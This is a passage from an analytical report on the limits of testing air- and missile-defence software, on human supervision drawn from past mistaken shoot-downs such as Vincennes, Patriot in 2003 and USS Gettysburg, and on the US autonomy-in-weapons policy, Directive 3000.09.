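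Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to record how a program's failure rate falls as engineers remove faults, then extend the trend. In one experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 faults to meet the airliner requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing.

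The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if they fail together once in ten million hours, testers would probably not see it happen in 100 years of running the system. They might conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 1,000. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 teams' versions of one program were tested, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

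Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. They considered an observer who starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For that observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, so showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would first require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

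The same arithmetic applies to an air-defence network, though it may not need to be as reliable as an airliner's flight controls. Suppose a government will accept at most one wrongful engagement per decade from 100 batteries operating continuously. By the rule of three, all 100 batteries would have to operate for about 30 years without a wrongful engagement or a relevant software change to show with 95% confidence that the network meets that limit.

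None of this proves that software is unreliable. Littlewood and Strigini note that the Bell telephone network's switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, but engineers knew this only after many switches had been in service. In their 2011 article, they also denied having set one numerical limit for all software. The reliability that testers can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence they can practically collect.

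A practical response is to design the surrounding system so that the software does not have to be nearly perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, for example, engineers had to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so plants needed separate protection. In air defence, a separate lock could prevent weapons from firing into an airliner's route, whatever the classifier's output. The lock would have its own failure rate, and it would also prevent weapons from firing at a cruise missile flying along that route.

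### How earlier evidence can reduce the number

Testers rarely start with no knowledge. A Bayesian analysis starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and updates it after each trial. Suppose the evidence from before the test is worth m failure-free trials, and the new version then completes n trials without failing. If the analyst initially considers all failure rates equally likely, the probability that the true rate is below p is

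1 − (1 − p)^(m + n + 1).

For p = 1%, this reaches 95% when m + n is 298. If an earlier version passed 400 trials and engineers judge each to be worth half a trial of the new version, m is 200 and the new version needs only 98 trials. If each old trial should have counted as only a tenth of a new one, m is 40 and the new version needs 258. The saving depends on how similar the engineers judge the two versions to be, and they should make that judgement before seeing the new results.

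This approach works well for modest claims, but a failure rate of one in a million requires m + n to be about three million. A developer who can run only 10,000 new trials must therefore already have evidence equivalent to about 2.99 million. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem with running time. An observer can expect a million hours without failure after 1,000 hours of testing only if they essentially already expected it before the test started.

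A good development record provides only limited assurance. If a company's last ten projects all met their requirements and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will do so is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but a company with ten successful radar programs may have little experience with software that decides when to fire.

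### The record of the US ground-based interceptor

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, shows how few trials a major weapon may have. *A First and Last Flight Test*, by its contractor Northrop Grumman, describes flight tests as the most realistic opportunity to exercise the system's software. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* lists 21 tests from October 1999 to December 2023, with 12 hits, eight misses and one "no-test".

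The alliance calculates a success rate of 57% from all 21 tests. But one of these, in May 2007, was a no-test in which the target malfunctioned and the interceptor never launched. Without it, the system hit its target in 12 of 20 attempts, or 60%. The table also shows the effect of scoring the glancing blow of 2006 as a miss, which may explain the American Physical Society's figure of 11 hits in 20 tests.

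| How to count | Hits | Attempts | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the no-test | 12 | 21 | 57% | 34–78% |
| Exclude the no-test | 12 | 20 | 60% | 36–81% |
| Exclude the no-test and count 2006 as a miss | 11 | 20 | 55% | 32–77% |

The intervals matter more than the differences between the rows. A system with a true hit rate of 36% would have only a 2.5% chance of scoring 12 or more hits in 20 attempts, and a system with a true rate of 81% would have the same chance of scoring 12 or fewer. A record of 12 hits in 20 attempts is therefore reasonably compatible with any true rate between 36% and 81%.

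The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* counts ten interceptions in 18 attempts in its 2018 edition and 12 in 19 in its 2021 edition, although only one test took place in between. In that test, in March 2019, the agency fired two interceptors at one target, and it apparently counted two interceptions but one attempt. The agency's list of individual tests shows 11 successes and eight failures. A successful test in December 2023 brings the successes to 12.

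In October 2025 the agency defended the system in an internal memo, reportedly saying that its interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade". Senator Edward Markey, quoting the memo from a Bloomberg report, wrote to the Pentagon to accuse it of misleading the public and cited the overall rate of 55% (Markey, 2025).

The memo's figure matches the record, since all four tests from June 2014 to December 2023 succeeded. But four successes rule out only hit rates below about 47%, and the period starts just after a failure. The agency can fairly argue that the oldest tests involved different equipment, and the 2017 and 2023 tests used a newer version of the kill vehicle. The current hit rate may well be above 60%, but there are too few recent tests to show by how much.

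Markey also objected that testers knew the targets in advance, timed the launches perfectly and used no realistic decoys. If he is right, the hit rate in these tests may be higher than it would be in a real attack, however many such tests the agency adds. In addition, the target in December 2023 was an intermediate-range missile, not an intercontinental one.

New evidence is arriving slowly. DOT&E lists no live interception by this system in fiscal year 2025. In June 2025 a new radar tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile, but the system only simulated the interception. DOT&E had rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because it did not provide enough resources for future flight tests, and the agency has since begun revising its approach. According to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026), a replacement interceptor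 had not reached its design review by August 2026, after motor problems delayed it by 18 months.

These tests also included only targets that the crews were supposed to destroy, so even 20 hits in 20 attempts would not show whether the software would hold fire in response to a space rocket or a false warning.

### Firing four interceptors at one missile

Commanders can compensate for an unreliable interceptor by firing several. Mixed test results led the military to plan on at least two for each threat, according to The War Zone's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked*. If each interceptor has a 60% chance of hitting and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of four hits is

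1 − (1 − 0.6)⁴ = 97%.

Now suppose that one time in ten a shared fault makes all four miss. To keep the average hit rate at 60%, each interceptor must hit two times in three when the fault is absent. The chance of at least one hit becomes

0.9 × (1 − (1/3)⁴) = 89%.

The chance that the missile gets through has risen from less than 3% to 11%. Firing 20 interceptors would not help much, because the chance of a hit can never exceed 90%. The results are almost the same with the alliance's 57% hit rate, where the chance that the missile gets through rises from 3% to 12%.

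The figure of one in ten is invented, but shared faults are plausible. In three of the eight failed tests, the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster, though the cause may have differed each time. CSIS's *Ground-based Interceptor Development* attributes the vast majority of failures to inconsistent manufacturing and "test anomalies", and finds no fundamental flaw in the idea of destroying a missile by hitting it. Inconsistent manufacturing could make faults vary from one interceptor to the next, which would make a salvo more useful, or it could put the same bad part in every interceptor from one production batch.

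Software can make the failures even more closely related. In December 2004 a faulty software configuration stopped an interceptor from launching, and it would have stopped four interceptors if they had all shared it. If the network mistakes a decoy for the warhead, four working interceptors may all go after the decoy.

The only salvo test, in March 2019, showed that two interceptors can work together, but a single trial would probably miss a shared fault that appears one time in ten. The second interceptor launched about 50 seconds after the first, according to Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. The single-shot success rate is also uncertain. If it is 36%, four independent shots have an 83% chance of at least one success, and shared faults would lower that chance.

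### David Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an earlier American plan for a national missile shield to stop a Soviet nuclear attack. The plan led to the best-known argument about whether anyone could trust such a shield's software. In June 1985 David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from a panel advising the programme on computing and explained his reasons in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

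Parnas argued that engineers could not know in advance exactly which targets and decoys the software would face, or test the complete system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war. Large programs do not work properly when they are first put to real use. Developers make them dependable by correcting the faults that appear in service, but a nuclear attack would be over before anyone could find and correct one. Even if the software were good, nobody would have sufficient grounds for believing it. He did not expect artificial intelligence, mathematical proofs of programs or better programming methods to solve this problem.

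The remaining members of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers chose the right structure for the whole system. They criticised contractors for designing the sensors and weapons before the software. They proposed loosely coordinated groups of weapons that could fight with little central control. Each group would need simpler software, the loss of one would not disable the others, and engineers could test a few groups and infer how the whole system would perform.

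Parnas replied that the groups would need one another's data to track missiles and recognise decoys. Each group's software would itself be large, and the groups could affect one another in ways not evident from their planned messages. His objection to inferring the whole network's behaviour from tests of its parts seems right, because that inference requires the parts to be independent, and sharing data and software makes them less so. The Eastport group gave the better practical advice, since a decentralised network can at least limit how far some faults spread.

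The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, examined the dispute in 1988 and found a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war. It based this judgement on experience with large software systems and saw little prospect that advances in software engineering would soon solve the problem. The office gave no numerical estimate of the probability, and the available evidence would not have supported one.

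### Which parts of Parnas's argument still hold

Parnas's argument remains strong for a large nuclear attack. Nobody can stage such an attack as a test, the attacker's decoys are still partly unknown, and the attack would end before engineers could repair anything. Lamb and Grego (2025) write in *Golden Dome* that no US system has yet demonstrated that it can intercept even one warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. Tests of Golden Dome's new connections can expose many faults, but they cannot provide the experience Parnas thought necessary.

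This argument is much weaker for regional defence, because Iron Dome, Patriot and the network that connects US systems in the Middle East have repeatedly faced real attacks, and engineers have corrected their software between attacks. DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency used an extensive analysis of real events in fiscal year 2025 to improve its software and add features to its test programme. Parnas said software becomes dependable through this process. The Army's command system followed a similar course, from a failed trial in 2016 to approval for full production in 2023.

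Engineers can now also use computers to prove that a small program obeys a precise rule, such as never sending a launch command without valid authorisation. But as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. No one has a complete formal description of how cruise missiles appear on every radar, so a proof cannot establish that a classifier will always recognise them.

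Parnas was mainly concerned with whether the shield would stop missiles. Some wrongful engagements are easier to study, because harmless aircraft fly every day and developers can check how the software would have treated them. But false alarms that look like a mass attack, as in 1979, are too rare for statistical testing.

### The comparison with driverless cars

Driverless cars also need software that rarely makes a fatal mistake. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show they were safe. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour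 would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not collect enough miles before putting self-driving cars into public use. Developers have since collected many of those miles in public service. By September 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, had reported 127 million miles with no human driver, and its fleet has continued to grow. Waymo estimates that its cars have far fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have on the same roads. These crashes are more common than deaths, so researchers can detect a difference in fewer miles.

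The software and the cars changed during those 127 million miles, so no single version drove them all. Most of the miles were also driven in a few cities, and they do not establish how the cars would perform on icy mountain roads. Even so, they are much better evidence than anyone had in 2016, and they show that a company can build a record by starting in limited areas and expanding gradually.

An air-defence network could do something similar for ordinary air traffic by recording what the software would have done without connecting it to weapons. A network against intercontinental missiles could not measure missed threats this way, because it may wait decades for its first attack, whereas a car meets real traffic on every trip. Ukraine faces enough drone attacks to measure how often its software misses a drone, but because its airspace is closed, it has almost no opportunity to test the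 software on airliner traffic.

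## Human supervision and the record of mistaken shoot-downs

A government that cannot test software well enough to trust it could have a person approve each shot, or watch the software and intervene. This would help only if the person had enough information to recognise the software's mistakes and did so in time. Crews have supervised highly automated air defences since the 1980s, and investigators have examined several of their worst errors in detail.

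### How many mistakes a supervisor has to catch

Suppose software would fire at a share w of harmless tracks, and its supervisor stops a share c of those shots. The share of harmless tracks that the network fires at is then

w × (1 − c).

If w is one in 1,000 and the government will accept only one in a million, the supervisor has to stop 99.9% of the wrongful shots. Stopping nine out of ten would bring the rate down only to one in 10,000.

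Testing a supervisor to that standard is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that a crew misses no more than one wrongful shot in 1,000, testers would have to present the crew with about 3,000 wrongful shots, and the crew would have to stop them all. Testers would also need to mix in real threats, because otherwise a crew that rejected everything would pass. If a crew wrongly vetoed 5% of correct shots, it would let through about 40 extra missiles in an attack by 800.

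The value of c also depends on what caused the mistake. If the software makes a mistake because of a faulty transponder reader, a supervisor whose display relies on the same reader may see no reason to object.

### Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

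The Navy's investigators compared the crew's memories with the ship's Aegis recordings. The recordings showed a climbing aircraft sending a civil transponder code. But crew members had reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and some had said the aircraft was descending toward the ship. The investigators thought an operator had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft at the airport. They suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what the crew saw.

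The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The displays showed altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, and the ship had no equipment to hear the airliner talking to civil controllers. The captain of a nearby US frigate, the Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat.

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's findings support the narrower claim that the system had the correct altitude and code. It had not labelled the aircraft an airliner. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the Navy acquired and developed the software contributed to the accident. This is compatible with human error, because a crew under attack may not use correct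 data that the display makes hard to read.

An Iranian crew made a similar mistake on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq. The crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. According to Iran's investigators, the crew had moved its missile unit without realigning it, so directions on its display were wrong by 107 degrees and the departing airliner seemed to be approaching. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not get through, and he fired without the required permission.

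Civil controllers had the missing information. They knew what the airliner was, and it was on its assigned route with a working transponder. A Canadian government team later found no evidence that Iran had planned the shoot-down, but it criticised Iran for keeping its airspace open and for publishing little evidence to support its account.

Iran's rules already required a person to approve the shot and required the operator to hold fire if he could not reach his commanders, but neither rule prevented the launch. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, groups both airliners with Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people.

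### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

In the Iranian case a person broke a rule, but the US Army's Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq mostly did what the Army had taught them, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of what went wrong.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British defence ministry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered types from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery was still waiting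 for some of its communications equipment. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether their radar was under attack.

Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to check targets before firing. They left Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no missile to find, the interceptor's own seeker picked up a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

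An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and suspected the board of judging him in hindsight. The safeguard had also made the situation more dangerous, because an order that sounded like preparation now had the effect of an order to fire.

Having a person approve each shot would not necessarily have helped. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot at a wrongly identified track. Army guidance, repetitive drills and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

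He traces part of the problem to Patriot's origins. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. A high risk of firing at the wrong object was acceptable for Safeguard. Patriot worked much lower, where aircraft and missiles are easier to confuse, and the Army had not properly considered the difference.

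After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more interceptors in that war. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission first, so the new rule prevented wrongful engagements but made missed threats more likely. No more missiles came, so there is no record of how many the batteries would have missed under the rule.

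### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at a US carrier group in the Red Sea. The cruiser Gettysburg, which was responsible for the group's air defence, fired two missiles at F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier. The first destroyed its target after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

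The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. According to Air Force Times, the ship's crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown" and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew then mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Link 16, which would normally have shared the jets' positions, had failed for about three hours that evening.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the equipment that signals aircraft and identifies friendly ones by their replies. The sailors on watch did not know it was not working, so they could not tell an aircraft that had failed to reply from one whose reply the ship had failed to process. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems.

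Some people in the group did notice the mistake. A military lawyer saw friendly tracks where the supposed missile was, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The extra time helped little because the people with the right information did not get it to the person making the decision.

The investigators put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises poor joint training and the crew's failure to challenge the mistake.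 The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

Better training would probably have helped, but a Navy officer told reporters that the equipment's identification fault affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis, according to TWZ. Until it corrected the fault, careful supervisors on other ships could have lacked the same information.

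### Mistakes between aircraft in 2026

Two recent cases concern identification by aircrews, and there is no public evidence that autonomous software chose the target in either. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. A statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the aircraft down by mistake.

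A day later, people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that aircrews should first send an identification query and, if they get no friendly answer, look at the other aircraft. It was unclear whether the F-15Es' identification equipment was on. CENTCOM was still investigating, so the Kuwaiti fighter's role was unconfirmed.

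A US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary assessment that another US aircraft had targeted it by mistake, after Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. It is not clear whether anything hit the F-16, and the full investigation is still under way.

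The Pentagon announced on 6 December that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (2026). Anyone counting such accidents will have to search for both terms.

### When nobody fired

Supervisors can also fail by doing nothing. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery protecting Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

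GAO traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer cut off the remaining digits, which produced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

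A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time. The radar detected the missile, but the software then looked for it in the wrong place and found nothing, so it did not treat the detection as a target.

Two weeks before the attack, the Army had learned from Israeli data that the system's accuracy declined after hours of continuous use. New software arrived at Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock, but the Army had warned crews only about "very long" running times, without saying how long that was. The system never proposed a shot, so a supervisor watching for wrong decisions had nothing to correct.

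The drone attack on Tower 22 in January 2024 is harder to classify. Early accounts from US officials differed over whether the outpost had confused the drone with a returning friendly one or had never detected it because it flew so low. The outpost needed a better way to identify drones if it confused the two, or a better sensor if it never detected the attacking drone. A more alert supervisor might have helped only in the first case.

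### Why supervisors accept wrong answers

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its performance justifies. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

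Loss of alertness is a separate problem. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who mostly watch are less aware of what the system is doing, so they notice an abnormal situation later and take longer to respond. Long periods without a failure also give them less reason to check. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to stay highly alert for hours while nothing happens.

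More training would help, but it has limits. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added practice on cases like the two shoot-downs. But Hawley found that, as of 2017, training was still too short and soldiers moved to other jobs before becoming experts. The rare, confusing situations that need a skilled supervisor are also the hardest to reproduce in a simulator.

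*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how people respond to advice when they have little time. About 9,000 adults in nine countries used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

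Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people too trusting. Participants also changed their answers more often if they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and less often if they themselves had done well in practice.

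The effect of AI knowledge is fairly small, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. The participants were also members of the public, not operators, and a short online task cannot show how a crew would behave after ten uneventful hours.

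Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets changed their answers only about 60% as often and paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. This is encouraging, but the cadets had got 77% of their practice rounds right, against 52% for the comparison group, so they needed advice less. The experiment cannot separate the effect of military training from the effect of greater skill at the task.

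Real supervisors also get little practice at catching mistakes, because a good system makes few of them. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Even a supervisor who reasons perfectly may approve a rare mistake. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 recommendations to fire are right. The supervisor sees something odd about one of them, and such oddities are 20 times as common when a recommendation is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this one is wrong are

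(1 / 999) × 20 ≈ 1 / 50.

There is still a 98% chance that the recommendation to fire is right. The supervisor should overrule it only if a wrongful engagement would be more than about 50 times as bad as a missed threat. That could be true if the target might be either an airliner or a small drone, but probably not if it might be a missile heading toward a crowded ship. A supervisor can therefore approve a wrongful shot without being careless or biased. Better information would help more than telling the supervisor to be more sceptical.

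### Whether software would have done better

Supporters of automation can point out that people made the final decision in many of these accidents. Software does not panic or tire, even when comparing a hundred altitude readings. If Aegis had automatically checked whether Flight 655 was climbing and shown the captain a clear warning, he might not have fired. In Tehran, software could have blocked any launch that lacked an authorisation code, whatever the operator believed.

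The other cases give less support to this argument. Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado and, before the F-18 was shot down, produced a false missile track. On the Gettysburg, software making the decision alone would have received the same faulty identification data as the crew. It might have done better if it had been programmed to disregard a missing reply whenever the equipment was faulty, but it would first have had to detect the fault. Too little is known about the two cases from 2026 to say whether software would have helped.

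Most of the plausible improvements would use software to stop a person from firing, rather than to fire on its own. Such a check can be useful even if nobody would trust the same software to choose targets. However, like a lock that prevents firing along airliners' routes, it would sometimes block a shot at a real missile.

Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts the case for a high level of automation against large numbers of ballistic missiles. He objects to using the same automatic mode in other situations without asking whether it is suitable.

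To know whether software would have done better than crews overall, analysts need to count the crews' correct decisions as well as their accidents. It is easy to imagine software that would have prevented a known accident, because everyone now knows which information mattered. But the same software might have made mistakes on some of the tracks that crews judged correctly.

### Why the accidents do not give an error rate

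An error rate needs a denominator, the number of times the error could have happened. Hawley provides one of the few available, writing that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the war, and estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. The table shows how much the error rate depends on the choice of denominator.

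| What is counted | Number | Rate implied by two shoot-downs |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition missions | about 41,000 | about one in 20,000 |
| Opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft | millions | about one in a million or lower |

All three rates are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The 18% is the share of engagements that hit the wrong target, and it depends heavily on how few missiles Iraq fired. A pilot would care more about the risk per mission. The rate per observation is closest to a classifier's false-alarm rate, but many of those observations were of the same aircraft, so they were not independent trials.

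Two accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely, even when the number of missions is known. For 41,000 independent missions, the 95% interval runs from about one shoot-down in 170,000 missions to one in 5,700. The figures also come from one war, with particular software and crews, so they are weak evidence of how another network would perform over a country at peace.

We can learn even less from the accidents about how well people supervise. There would have been two shoot-downs if Patriot had wrongly classified 100 friendly aircraft and crews had stopped 98 of the shots, or if it had wrongly classified only two and crews had stopped neither. Yet c, the share of mistakes that crews caught, would be 98% in the first case and zero in the second. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but nobody seems to have published a full count of the mistakes that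 crews caught.

Investigations usually follow failures, so when an officer correctly decides to wait on an ambiguous track, there is rarely a report for researchers to find. Collections of accidents therefore contain many bad human decisions and few good ones. Stanislav Petrov's refusal in 1983 to believe a Soviet warning of an American missile attack is famous partly because records of such decisions are rare. The same bias affects accounts of machines, since nobody investigates the thousands of tracks that Aegis or Patriot classified correctly.

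Hawley writes that specialists in human performance are good at predicting what kinds of error an automated system will cause, but very poor at predicting how many there will be or when. He had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, and after the 2003 war a member of the investigating team told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened. The accident record is good evidence of how supervision fails, but it cannot show whether a crew stops half of the software's mistakes or 99.9% of them.

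Trials can supply some of the missing numbers, because testers know what every track is and can record every correct decision and every mistake. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script, but he does not say how often. To compare people fairly with software, testers would have to give both the same tracks, the same faulty equipment and the same few seconds to decide.

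## Who judges whether the evidence is enough

Even well-designed trials only produce error rates, and someone then has to decide whether those rates are low enough to let the software fire. In the United States, senior Pentagon officials make that decision under a policy called Directive 3000.09. They rely partly on an independent test office, which lost two-thirds of its civilian positions in 2025.

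### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A network with a human on the loop therefore counts as autonomous, even though that person can stop it. If an operator has to select each target, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, even when software finds and ranks the targets and times the shot.

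The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the 2012 version, and it does not appear in the 2023 version either. Weapons must instead allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the directive permits weapons that select their own targets, that judgement could be a commander's decision about where and when to switch the system on.

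Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second.

In the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", such as airliners. Before fielding, they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and that crews can understand its displays and switch it off. Lawyers must have reviewed the weapon, and engineers must have shown that they can quickly correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and input data, which helps guard against distribution shift.

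The officials must review a new version if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ "substantially" from what they approved. The directive does not explain how this applies to a retrained model, which might have the same design and purpose but different internal numbers throughout. It separately requires tests to confirm that software changes have not weakened critical safety features.

### The exemption for defending bases and ships

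Some defensive weapons do not need the senior review. To be exempt, a weapon must operate under human supervision, target objects rather than people, and provide local defence against an attack that is very sudden or large enough to overwhelm the defenders. It must protect an installation, ship or other platform with people in it, though the launcher can be elsewhere on the network. Exempt weapons must still undergo realistic testing.

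The exemption makes sense for a gun like Phalanx, since a ship's crew could die while waiting for someone to approve each shot. But it also seems to cover the automatic mode of Patriot, a weapon with a record of wrongful engagements. A US Army battery was using that mode when it shot down a Navy F-18 in 2003.

It is unclear how much of Golden Dome would qualify for the exemption. A battery protecting an airbase probably would, but a network covering a whole city is harder to describe as local defence of an installation. Orbital interceptors fit worst, because they would destroy missiles over another continent. The exemption also requires an operator who can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, and Lisa Porter argued that nobody could supervise these engagements in time. If she is right, orbital interceptors that choose their own targets would need the senior review.

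The public may not learn which route the Pentagon chooses. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on how the review applied to particular weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent.

### No figure for an acceptable error rate

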